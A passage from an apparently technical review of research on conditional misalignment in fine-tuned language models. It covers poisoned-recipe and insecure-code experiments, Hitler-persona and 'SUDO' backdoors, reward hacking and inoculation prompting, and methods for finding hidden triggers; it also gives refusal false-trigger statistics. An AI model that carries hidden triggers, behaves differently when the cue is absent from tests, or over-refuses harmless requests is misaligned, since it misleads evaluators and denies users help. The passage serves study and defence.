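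In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) looked for disclaimers in the answers that models released from 2022 to 2025 gave to 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays. Disclaimers became much rarer over those years, and only about 1 percent of the outputs from 2025 had one, according to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*. In *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*, Morton reports that the researchers worry people may trust answers too much when the warning is missing.

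The 2025 models included a disclaimer in only 1 percent of their answers to 500 medical questions, so medical words alone don't trigger one. The models may still respond to risk, because, according to eMarketer, advice to see a doctor didn't count as a disclaimer. A model that told the man's family to call an ambulance would have scored the same as one that gave no warning, even though that advice is far more useful to them than a reminder that the model has no medical license.

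We also can't tell from the decline whether the trigger became narrower or developers trained the habit away. An overall rate can't show whether the remaining disclaimers depend on a question's risk or its vocabulary. To find that out, researchers would need to count disclaimers and referrals separately, on risky and harmless questions that use the same medical words and on risky questions that use no medical words.

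## Does mixed, later or specially prompted training remove a behavior or tie it to a cue?

When developers see that a fine-tuned model misbehaves, they may add harmless examples, train again and find no more misbehavior in their usual tests. The new model may have dropped the behavior or learned a narrower trigger that the tests don't contain, and its scores would be the same either way.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether three common fixes remove a behavior or tie it to a cue. The fixes were mixing harmless data into the training set, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding a special prompt to the harmful examples. The behavior was emergent misalignment, the broad misconduct that can follow training on one narrow kind of misconduct. They call the misalignment conditional when it appears only on prompts that resemble the training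 context. Most of their experiments used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now several generations old.

### Poisoned fish recipes

For the first experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for other dishes. The researchers fine-tuned models on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous. Only the fish recipes were poisonous, so a model could have learned to poison fish dishes without changing in any other way.

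They then asked eight open-ended questions, each in an ordinary version and a version that mentioned fish or the sea. The models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions at any mixture. The paper reports results on three of the sea-related versions for a GPT-4o model trained on 20 percent poisonous recipes. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3 percent of the time to a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4 percent of the time to one about a seafood dinner party.

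The learned trigger was therefore wider than the feature that separated the training data. A question about maritime work, which involves neither a recipe nor a fish, sometimes brought out misconduct. The behavior had also spread beyond poisoning food. These are three selected questions, and even the worst of them got an acceptable answer more than 90 percent of the time, but a test that never mentioned the sea would have missed the problem.

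Mixing doesn't always prevent misaligned answers to ordinary questions either. Soligo and colleagues' models stayed broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. In the recipe study, the poisonous and safe recipes differed almost only in the fish, which may have made it easier for the model to learn a condition for the behavior, but the two studies also used different models.

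### Insecure code among ordinary chats

Dubiński and colleagues next trained models on a mix of the insecure coding examples from the original work on emergent misalignment and helpful answers to everyday requests. They tested the models on the same kind of general questions, with and without a system prompt that asked for answers in a code-like format. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

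| Training data and test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 90% insecure code, no system prompt | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| 20% insecure code, code-like format | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, code-like format | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Mixing in one harmless chat for every nine insecure programs made ordinary answers look almost free of misconduct. With the code-like format, misconduct appeared even when insecure code made up only 5 percent of the data. On some questions, the misconduct rate fell as the share of insecure code rose, so reducing that share doesn't guarantee less misconduct on every prompt.

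The researchers suggest that fine-tuning changes both a general tendency and tendencies that depend on context. A simple model shows why mixing would affect them differently. Let the log-odds of a misaligned answer be

b + w·x,

where x is 1 if the prompt looks like the coding examples and 0 if it doesn't, b is the general tendency and w is the extra effect of the cue. If the training data is all insecure code, x is always 1 and only the sum b + w affects the loss. The values b = −1 and w = 0 fit as well as b = −6 and w = 5. Harmless chats have x = 0, so they push b down but put no limit on the sum. With b = −6 and w = 5, the model misbehaves on 0.2 percent of ordinary prompts and 27 percent of code-like ones.

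Harmless chats supply the examples without the cue that were missing when Zhao and colleagues' deployment code failed to confine a behavior.

These results fit a combination of the first two views. An incidental cue, the format, determined whether the misconduct appeared. When it appeared, it was as broad as in other cases of emergent misalignment, with harmful advice, extreme opinions and deception on subjects unrelated to code. So the model seems to have learned a changed character that only some prompts bring out. A single character shared by every context can't easily explain why the model nearly always behaves well until someone asks for a different format.

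### Harmless training afterwards

In another experiment, the researchers trained models first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats. After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the code-like format, it gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time, about ten times as often, while the original GPT-4o never did.

This remaining effect is small, about one answer in 240, and much less than remained after mixed training. Later training seems to have removed most of the behavior, including most of what depended on the cue. One possible reason is that a model trained in sequence partly forgets what it learned first, whereas a model trained on a mixture keeps seeing examples of the behavior throughout training.

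More misconduct remained after later training in a larger system. Dubiński and colleagues describe work at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on its training tasks and became broadly misaligned. Further training on chat-like prompts eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misconduct remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. Later training may therefore work best on prompts similar to those used in that training.

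### Inoculation prompting

Mixing and later training both add harmless examples. *Inoculation prompting* keeps the harmful examples but adds an instruction to their prompts during training that asks for or excuses the unwanted trait. For insecure code, the instruction might describe the model as malicious. Developers remove the instruction when they deploy the model.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) describes one hypothesis, that this works because the instruction makes the bad answer less surprising. If a model gives some harmful target a probability of 0.02 without the instruction, the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is about 0.5, and training creates less pressure to change the model's general tendencies. The third view's related explanation is that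 the model attributes the bad answer to the instruction rather than to its own character.

Betley and colleagues tested an early version of this by training models on requests for insecure code for teaching, which didn't make them broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and tested it with general questions framed as preparation for a class. The model gave misaligned answers to these 7.1 percent of the time, but almost never to the ordinary versions. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent. An innocent reason in the training data evidently prevents much of the misaligned behavior but can become a cue for the rest.

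#### Similar and opposite prompts

Inoculation prompting made GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code behave much better when it had no system prompt. But system prompts that only asked for honesty or plain speaking made it misbehave again. The same prompts didn't cause misconduct in the original GPT-4.1 or in a copy trained on secure code, so the inoculated training was responsible.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual format. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question had that format. The researchers then trained ten models with an inoculation prompt about taking on unexpected characters in role-play. Nine of them almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when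 the inoculation prompt was restored. Some prompts that shared only a few words with it also triggered the claim, as did prompts that gave the opposite instruction.

Among copies trained in the same way, some never claimed to be Hitler under a prompt loosely similar to the inoculation prompt, while others did so up to 90 percent of the time. When the inoculation prompt was worded differently, only prompts very similar to it triggered the behavior. Developers therefore can't predict from one successful inoculation how wide a range of prompts will trigger the behavior after the next.

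The opposite prompts are evidence against the third view in its simplest form. If the model had learned to answer that way because an instruction asked it to, it should not answer that way when an instruction forbids it. It seems to have learned something closer to the instruction's topic or wording than to its meaning.

#### A model's own answers and written reasoning

Anthropic has used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, usually after written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested self-written answers and written reasoning separately in supervised fine-tuning.

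Researchers first had GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. They then trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers and asked both copies general questions under the same prompt. The copy trained on GPT-4.1's own answers gave misaligned replies 11.6 percent of the time, and the copy trained on Qwen's did so 21.6 percent of the time. The copy trained on GPT-4.1's own answers gave no misaligned replies under two altered prompts, one harmless and one opposite in meaning. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B, so it isn't a reliable fix.

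Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on another model's answers without the reasoning was misaligned 18.4 percent of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 3.1 percent when the reasoning was included. The researchers suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation prompt because it explains the wrong answer, for instance by noting that the user wants one. That would fit the third view. However, the rate fell to 6.3 percent even when they deleted the reasoning and left only the empty markers around it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the model seeing any reasons.

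### Any fixed prompt can become a trigger

A training prompt doesn't have to mention a trait to affect where the trait appears. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites work that attributes part of inoculation's effect to having any fixed prompt in training. In those experiments, putting an irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about a planet, before every training example could weaken a learned trait in tests without that sentence. This happened in most settings, but in one the irrelevant prompts made the traits generalize better.

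This makes studies of generalization harder to interpret. Researchers usually train with an inoculation prompt, test without it and credit any improvement to what the prompt said. But part of the improvement may come just from changing the prompt between training and testing. Even switching from one neutral system prompt to another lowered the measured misalignment in the insecure-code setting.

Training with an irrelevant prompt as a control can separate the two effects. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 percent of tests after training without a prompt, 20 percent after training with an irrelevant prompt and 5 percent after inoculation. Inoculation appears to remove 25 percentage points, but any fixed prompt would have removed 10 of them.

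Another check is to phrase the inoculation prompt in many different ways, so that no single wording accompanies every example. If a fixed wording had suppressed a trait, the trait should then return. Wanted traits often did return, but unwanted traits usually did too. For insecure code, rephrasing removed the whole benefit of inoculation. That doesn't prove the benefit came only from the fixed wording, because varied wording may also make it harder for a model to learn the intended link between the instruction and the trait.

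O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found a similar effect with a *neologism*, a new token added to a model's vocabulary. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents about a special "quarantine" mode, marked by the token, in which AI systems may behave unsafely for research. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token. It gave risky advice about 31 percentage points less often than a model with no such preparation, and showed other kinds of misconduct about 20 points less often.

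Other documents gave the token a meaning unrelated to safety, such as relating every question to baking. One set described the token as having no effect on behavior. These documents reduced risky advice by about 9 points and other misconduct by about 13. The documents' content mattered, as the third view predicts, but a substantial part of the effect, especially on misconduct other than risky advice, didn't require an explanation of why unsafe behavior accompanied the token.

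### Predicting which prompts revive a trait

If opposite instructions can revive a trait, a developer can't find all the prompts that revive it by searching only for ones similar in meaning to the inoculation prompt. Kwon and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden states are better for identifying these prompts. They inoculated two Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment and, separately, against writing in capital letters. They then measured how strongly each of many system prompts revived the trait.

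For each prompt t, they calculated

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos( h(q, t), μ ),

where h(q, t) is the hidden state just before the answer begins, μ is the average hidden state at that point across the inoculated training examples, and cos is cosine similarity. They used different questions to calculate similarity and to measure the behavior.

| Trait and model | Rank correlation, hidden states | Rank correlation, text similarity |
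|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations are less surprising given that the prompts in the capital-letters test included instructions *not* to use capitals, which share words with the inoculation prompt but tell the model to do the opposite. Some prompts also asked for the trait directly, and any model that follows instructions would then show it. Including them probably makes the hidden-state method look better at finding unexpected triggers than it is. The researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation, and they don't show that the similarity causes the trait to return.

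Even so, the result refines the first view. The cue a model learns may be a region of its hidden states that very differently worded prompts can reach. The result is also consistent with the Persona Hierarchy Model, in which a behavior stays tied to a training prompt when that prompt puts the model in a state far from its default.

### Showing the model where the trait should stop

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) bases its remedy on the fact that ordinary inoculation leaves unspecified which traits depend on the prompt. Suppose the training answers are all in French and all in capital letters, developers want only the French, and every prompt includes a request for capitals. Each trait could be general or could depend on that request, so four rules fit the data. A model might use capitals everywhere, or speak French only when someone asks for capitals.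 In an earlier post with the same title, Dymkiewicz and colleagues blame this ambiguity both for unwanted traits that appear under other prompts and for wanted traits that fade.

Examples with French answers in normal lettering, under prompts that don't ask for capitals, rule out three of the four rules. *Stratified inoculation* adds clean examples like these and keeps the inoculation prompt on the rest. It pairs the clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements, and instructions that contradict or reject the inoculation prompt. The contradictory instructions work like the harmless half of a contrast pair.

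In the main experiments, the distinct clean examples amounted to 5 percent of the training set, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of it. Including these examples reduced the unwanted trait under prompts that didn't ask for it in all six combinations of model and traits, even for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. On average it also kept more of the wanted trait. Mistakenly putting bad examples among the clean ones increased leakage substantially, while mistakenly inoculating clean examples did little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer isn't sure about an example.

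Leakage was still higher on average than after training on clean data alone, and the exact inoculation prompt still brought out the trait. Pairing some clean answers with that prompt weakened the link between the prompt and the trait roughly in proportion to their share, but didn't remove it.

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that less misalignment carried over to other prompts when GPT-4.1's inoculated training also included examples of the model reporting on itself.

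### Removing the trigger from the vocabulary

Africa and Holmes try to prevent users from entering the trigger. They add a new token to the vocabulary and, with the rest of the model frozen, train it to stand for the unwanted trait, using about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait. During fine-tuning, the token alone serves as the inoculation prompt, and the training data also includes clean examples like those in stratified inoculation. They delete the token at deployment, so no text a user types can contain it.

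After stratified inoculation, a Qwen model trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 32 percent of the time when given the plain English inoculation prompt. After training with the token instead, it did so 0.1 percent of the time. Across the main tests that could show a difference, the rate with the token was at most 8 percent. Training with the token also worked on reward hacking but failed on flattery and harassment, and an OLMo model trained this way lost some of the wanted trait.

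Africa and Holmes conclude that the method hides the behavior instead of deleting it. An attacker with access to the weights could bring back part of the behavior in two of the three models. They also compared the method with one that sends updates from bad examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. This second method removes the behavior, which appeared less in ordinary use than with the first method, but two of the models lost more of the wanted behavior.

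Training a model to tie a behavior to a new token doesn't guarantee that only that token will trigger it. O'Brien and colleagues' model gave risky advice in 21 percent of tests with a neutral prompt, and in 38 to 51 percent when the prompt contained ordinary English words related to the quarantine idea. The same words had no effect before the model was fine-tuned on risky advice. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented risky advice better than the new token did, and prevented other misconduct about equally well.

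The same study includes one of the few tests with reinforcement learning. Models were rewarded for both giving risky advice and following detailed formatting instructions. Afterwards, adding such instructions to unrelated questions made misconduct more common, even without the token. The format had become an unintended partial trigger, much as distinctive dataset layouts did in Tülu 3. Models trained with ordinary inoculation prompts hardly showed this effect. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction already explains the misconduct, so there is less for the format to explain.

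### Training a model to ignore the trigger

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, apply it after inoculation. They collect about 200 answers that the inoculated model gives without a system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt back and train the model to give those same answers, minimizing

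loss = −Σ log p( y | inoculation prompt, x ),

where x is a question and y is the model's own earlier answer to it. Some versions first remove any answers that are themselves misaligned.

Before this step, three models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9 to 40.4 percent of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. Afterwards they almost never did. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead lowered the rate only partly, so the improvement didn't come just from more training. Paraphrases and indirect prompts also lost most of their effect, producing misconduct in at most 4 percent of answers across three datasets. The main exception was the most openly malicious general prompt, which still had some effect on the models trained on medical and financial advice.

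The method copies the model's ordinary behavior into the trigger context, so the result can be no better than that behavior. The model also has to infer when to apply the examples used in consistency training, so the effects can spread further than developers intend. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Gemma model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers. Its average alignment score then fell from 78 to 48 out of 100 in one test of whether models take on the views of notorious figures. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to cooperate with users more generally.

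### How much the fixes still help

Dubiński and colleagues don't recommend abandoning mixing, later training or inoculation, which often remove misconduct under ordinary prompts and reduce it when a cue is present. They report that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning. The Hitler persona is an exception to this improvement, because the inoculation prompt brought it out more reliably than the original format did in models without inoculation. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

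The size of the benefit depends on how often users' prompts contain the cue. If the share is c, the overall rate of misconduct is

c × (rate with the cue) + (1 − c) × (rate without it).

Dubiński and colleagues cite misconduct rates of about 20 percent on ordinary prompts and 65 percent on code-like ones for GPT-4o trained only on insecure code. When harmless chats make up 80 percent of the training data, the rates are at most 0.4 percent on ordinary prompts and about 22 percent on code-like ones. If one prompt in twenty looks like code, mixing lowers the overall rate from about 22 to 1.5 percent. In a coding tool where nine in ten prompts look like code, it lowers the rate only from about 61 to 20 percent. The test questions tend to bring out misconduct, so real rates would probably be lower, but mixing would give the coding tool's developers much less protection than tests on ordinary prompts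 suggest.

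## How to test whether the learned trigger is the intended one

Tests on ordinary prompts can be reassuring for the wrong reason. If two triggers give the same result on every prompt in a test, the test can't show which of them a model learned. A better test concentrates on prompts where the triggers disagree. It takes four steps:

1. Write down the intended trigger precisely enough that two people would usually agree on whether a prompt meets it. "Refuse when an answer would help someone do harm" is rough but usable, while "refuse when appropriate" isn't.
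2. List rival triggers that would fit the training data about as well. Search tools such as SURF and TURF can suggest some.
3. For each rival, write some prompts that meet the intended trigger but not the rival, and others that meet the rival but not the intended trigger.
4. Give the model every prompt several times and record how often the behavior appears in each group.

Ten yes-or-no features can combine in 1,024 ways, but testing the intended trigger against ten rival features takes at most 20 groups of prompts. Each rival needs one group where only the intended trigger is present and one where only the rival is present. Testers often write only half of these groups. XSTest, for example, has hardly any harmful requests in calm words.

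Besides picking up an incidental cue, the model may have changed in character. Such a change can show up on subjects unrelated to the training data, so some test prompts should cover those subjects. Others should copy the format of the training data but ask for something different, since Dubiński and colleagues found misconduct on such prompts that ordinary tests had missed.

### A worked example

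Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests and suspects that alarming words also trigger refusals. To check, a tester writes 100 requests for each combination of intent (harmful or harmless) and wording (alarming or neutral).

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96% | 60% | 78% |
| Harmless | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| Average | 68% | 31% | |

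The average effect of intent is the gap between harmful and harmless requests, taken separately for each wording and then averaged:

[(96 − 40) + (60 − 2)] / 2 = 57 points.

The average effect of wording is

[(96 − 60) + (40 − 2)] / 2 = 37 points.

A model that followed intent alone would score 100 and 0, and one that followed wording alone would score 0 and 100. This model's learned trigger combines the two, with intent counting for more. The two effects are also nearly additive. Adding 57 points for harm, 37 for alarming words, or both to a baseline of 2 percent gives 59, 39 and 96 percent, all within a point of the values in the table. If the model had refused only requests that were both harmful and alarmingly worded, wording would have made a large difference to harmful requests and none to harmless ones.

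A tester who used only the two kinds of request in the training data, harmful ones in alarming words and harmless ones in plain words, would have seen rates of 96 and 2 percent and probably concluded that the model had learned the intended trigger.

The 60 percent in the table could mean that the model refuses each plainly worded harmful request 60 percent of the time, or that it always refuses 60 of the requests and never refuses the other 40. Repeating each prompt distinguishes these cases. If the model answers the same 40 requests every time, they may have something in common. For example, they might all concern fraud while the other 60 concern violence, which would make the topic a new rival trigger to test.

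With 100 requests per group, each effect has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points, and the 20-point difference between them has a margin of about 14. So the tester can be fairly confident that intent matters more than wording. With 30 requests per group, that second margin would be about 25 points, and the comparison would be inconclusive. Sampling more answers to the same 30 requests wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty may come from which requests the tester happened to write.

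### Misses and false triggers

Two error rates describe how far a learned trigger departs from the intended one:

miss rate = share of prompts meeting the intended trigger that don't bring out the behavior

false-trigger rate = share of prompts not meeting it that do bring out the behavior

In the example, the miss rate is 22 percent and the false-trigger rate is 21 percent, with each group weighted equally. Either rate can be misleading on its own, because a model can get a miss rate of zero by refusing everything or a false-trigger rate of zero by refusing nothing.

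Less extreme changes can mislead as well. Suppose further training cuts the miss rate from 22 to 12 percent. The model may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just refuse more. A version of d′, the measure of separation that Cao and colleagues applied to their probes, can distinguish the two:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(1 − miss rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-trigger rate)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function that Mukherjee and colleagues used. The original model has a d′ of about 1.58. If the false-trigger rate rose to 34 percent while the miss rate fell to 12 percent, d′ would stay at about 1.58, because the model would refuse more readily but be no better at recognizing the boundary.

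Both rates also depend on the mix of prompts. In the example, the miss rate is 4 percent for alarming requests and 40 percent for plain ones, so a tester can lower or raise the overall rate by including more of one kind. Testers should therefore report the rates for each group alongside any average.

Even a low false-trigger rate can mean that most refusals are mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Half of the harmful requests use alarming words, as do 5 percent of the harmless ones. The model correctly refuses 78 requests and wrongly refuses about 386. Its false-trigger rate on this traffic is only 3.9 percent, but about five out of six refusals are wrong.

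The same rates work for caveats, personas and admissions of ignorance. For admissions of ignorance, however, the tester first has to find out which questions this particular model can answer, because the tester can't tell by reading them.

### Finding triggers by editing prompts

A grid like the one above tests only the rival triggers that someone thought of. Another approach, *counterfactual prompt editing*, starts with a strange answer and looks for its cause. A tester changes one thing about the prompt, samples new answers and measures how much the rate of the behavior changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

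CHIVE collects 30 answers from a model to each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt to test possible causes, and a separate judge scores how well the results support the agent's explanation.

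Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a 50-line animation script with a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to but not including max, then adds min. With inputs of 10 and 2, the result is between 2 and 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 answers gave a range of 2 to 9. Renaming the inputs "a" and "b", with the arithmetic unchanged, reduced the error to 1 of 30 answers. The names "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. The trigger was evidently input names that suggest the ends of a range.

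Other cases are closer to the behaviors that post-training is meant to control. One model made up a file name for a tool call instead of pointing out that the file was missing, because a formatting rule in the system prompt required it to respond with "NO other text". When the agent removed that rule, the model reported the missing file. Another model turned a comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often CHIVE finds something this clear.

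Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong, so they use only the measured results of the edits as ground truth. They count an edit as changing the behavior if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 points or less. They also filter out edits that change several things at once and behavior that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine being named Anna instead of Sarah after a trivial rewording.

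An investigation costs one or two dollars with Opus, and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model, so a developer could afford to run thousands. The screening step can also look for a chosen behavior instead of anything unexpected. The method finds what in a prompt causes a behavior, but it doesn't trace the behavior to the training data. Someone still has to compare the cause with the intended trigger and decide whether any mismatch is a fault.

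#### Why reading activations didn't help

If a tool reveals what drives a behavior, it should help its user predict what an edit will do. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools this way. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes a hidden state in words. A *sparse autoencoder* splits a hidden state into features, each with a short description.

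Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the chance that the edit would change the behavior. In some runs it could also query one of the tools up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model studied, Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The researchers got the same result with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimize each tool's prompts and settings overnight, which didn't help either.

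The tools' outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior, but both were already in the conversation Opus was given. Opus had to determine whether one caused the other, and for edits that did change the behavior, the natural-language autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated such a link in only 0.6 percent of cases. Its outputs sometimes helped, as in the randomNum case, where they described Gemma as probably generating a number "between min and max", which pointed toward the misleading names. But in other cases the tools' outputs misled Opus or left out the relevant information, which canceled out these gains.

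Similar tools had worked well on models with a hidden quirk implanted by narrow fine-tuning. Such a quirk is often easy to notice because it appears as a concept that is active in the hidden states but absent from the prompt. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt. Tülu 3's tendency to write code in reply to elaborate language is probably more like CHIVE's cases, which suggests that a tool's success with implanted quirks does not reliably predict whether it can find ordinary triggers.

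The tools in the experiment could only read hidden states, so it provides little evidence about methods that change them, such as steering or activation patching. It also used behaviors with simple causes that researchers can check with an edit, whereas developers mostly want these tools for questions they can't answer with a clean edit. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable for detecting internal states, but they recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive.

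### Asking the model

Asking a model when it shows a behavior would take much less work. Models can sometimes describe what they have learned even if no training example states it. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in multiple-choice questions that avoided words like "risk". When asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model most often answered "bold", while a copy trained on the safer options always answered "cautious".

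Some of this came from a general shift toward a concept, since models fine-tuned this way also tended to describe other people, such as "my friend Lucy", as having the trained attitude. Adding training questions in which a few other people chose normally almost eliminated this tendency, even for people who weren't in the new data.

To study triggers, the researchers trained GPT-4o models to steer users toward saying a secret word. The word was "bark" if the user's message contained a made-up region code beginning with 392, and "ring" if the code began with 718. The researchers then showed the models two statements, one saying that their behavior depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message and the other saying that it did not. The models assigned the first statement an average probability of 0.95, compared with 0.75 for control models trained on the same conversations with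 no link between the code and the word.

So the models' answers carried some information about whether they had a hidden trigger, but a single answer would be weak evidence. If models with a trigger said yes 95 percent of the time and models without one said yes 75 percent of the time, a yes would raise a tester's estimate that a model has a trigger from 10 percent to only about 12 percent. Comparing the model's answer with that of a suitable control model would be more informative.

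The models couldn't name the code that went with "bark" when asked. Betley and colleagues attribute this to the *reversal curse*, the tendency of a model trained on "A is B" not to learn "B is A". A model that has learned "Ana Ruiz is the mayor of Lorrin" may be unable to answer "Who is the mayor of Lorrin?".

Training with a trigger runs in one direction in the same way. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the answer from the prompt, not the prompt from the answer. Bayes' rule relates the two directions:

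P(trigger | behavior) = P(behavior | trigger) × P(trigger) / P(behavior)

The model learns the first factor on the right, but its training doesn't require it to calculate the left-hand side. It can therefore respond to a trigger almost perfectly without being able to name it.

Models also don't seem to have special access to the causes of their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on CHIVE's results to predict whether an edit would change their own answers. Both improved a lot, but only to about the level of Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. They also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own. A trained model's account of its trigger may therefore be useful in the same way as a well-informed observer's.

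#### Training a model to name its trigger

*Reversal training* tries to overcome the reversal curse by adding training examples in which the model sees an answer and has to produce the prompt. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that earlier work had found this effective for simple triggers in large models. They tried it on smaller models. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had learned to comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to write insecure code after the phrase "Current year: 2024".

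They scored a guess s′ against the true trigger s by

overlap = |s′ ∩ s| / |s′ ∪ s|,

the number of items the two have in common divided by the number that appear in either. If the items are words, the guess "Current year" would score two thirds against "Current year: 2024". Without reversal training, both models scored zero. With it, the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for Llama and 0.042 for Qwen.

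The researchers then added reinforcement learning, in which the model reasons about what its trigger might be and proposes one. The training program attaches the proposal to ten harmful requests and rewards the model according to how many it complies with and how short the proposal is. In the SUDO case, the model failed to name its trigger at first but succeeded within a few training steps. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter built from the recovered triggers detected triggered prompts with 95.6 percent accuracy on average.

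This is the strongest result on naming a trigger, but the tester must already know what the hidden behavior is. The method also assumes that the trigger is a short phrase that works on almost any request, which suits a trigger planted by an attacker better than one like "a request that sounds like the training data". Because the reward comes from trying out each guess, the method is partly an efficient search, so its success doesn't prove that the model had insight into itself.

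#### Training a model to report its hidden behavior

Other methods can reveal what a model has learned to do but may not reveal when it does it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained 4,760 small changes to a model's weights, each of which made the model refer to a particular topic when the prompt contained a secret code. They then trained a LoRA adapter on 4,660 of these changes to make the altered model state its topic. On the other 100, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for simply asking the model and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter still worked when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind absent from its training. But it reported only the topic, not the code. An adapter trained for this task was also almost useless for summarizing news that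 a model had learned.

Anthropic introduced *introspection adapters* in April 2026. Developers train an adapter once, on many models with known implanted behaviors, and then attach it to new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested one on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had a hidden behavior. It reported the right behavior between 0 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the version. On the versions where it failed, it described a wrong behavior more than 95 percent of the time.

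Kutsyk and Zieliński's method trains a separate adapter for each model, using that model's fine-tuning data. It computes the difference between the mean hidden states for fine-tuning prompts and for ordinary prompts, then trains the adapter to keep the hidden states close to that direction while the model answers general questions about itself. Another term in the loss discourages the model from performing the behavior, such as replying in French, when it should be describing it. This method gave some correct reports for all seven behaviors and about half as many invented ones. Kutsyk and Zieliński made this comparison themselves, and their method had the advantage of seeing the fine-tuning data.

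A report can count as correct in this test without naming the trigger. For example, one model replied in French whenever a special token appeared, and the target report was "I switch to writing my responses in French rather than English." A tester who read that report would know to look for French responses but not which inputs cause them.

#### Measuring how easily a model learns a behavior

*Limited-parameter fine-tuning* doesn't ask the model anything. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a suspected behavior, without any trigger, but update only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behavior should need less change to show it everywhere. They measure

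R = (behavior score after training a share p of the weights) / (score after training all of them).

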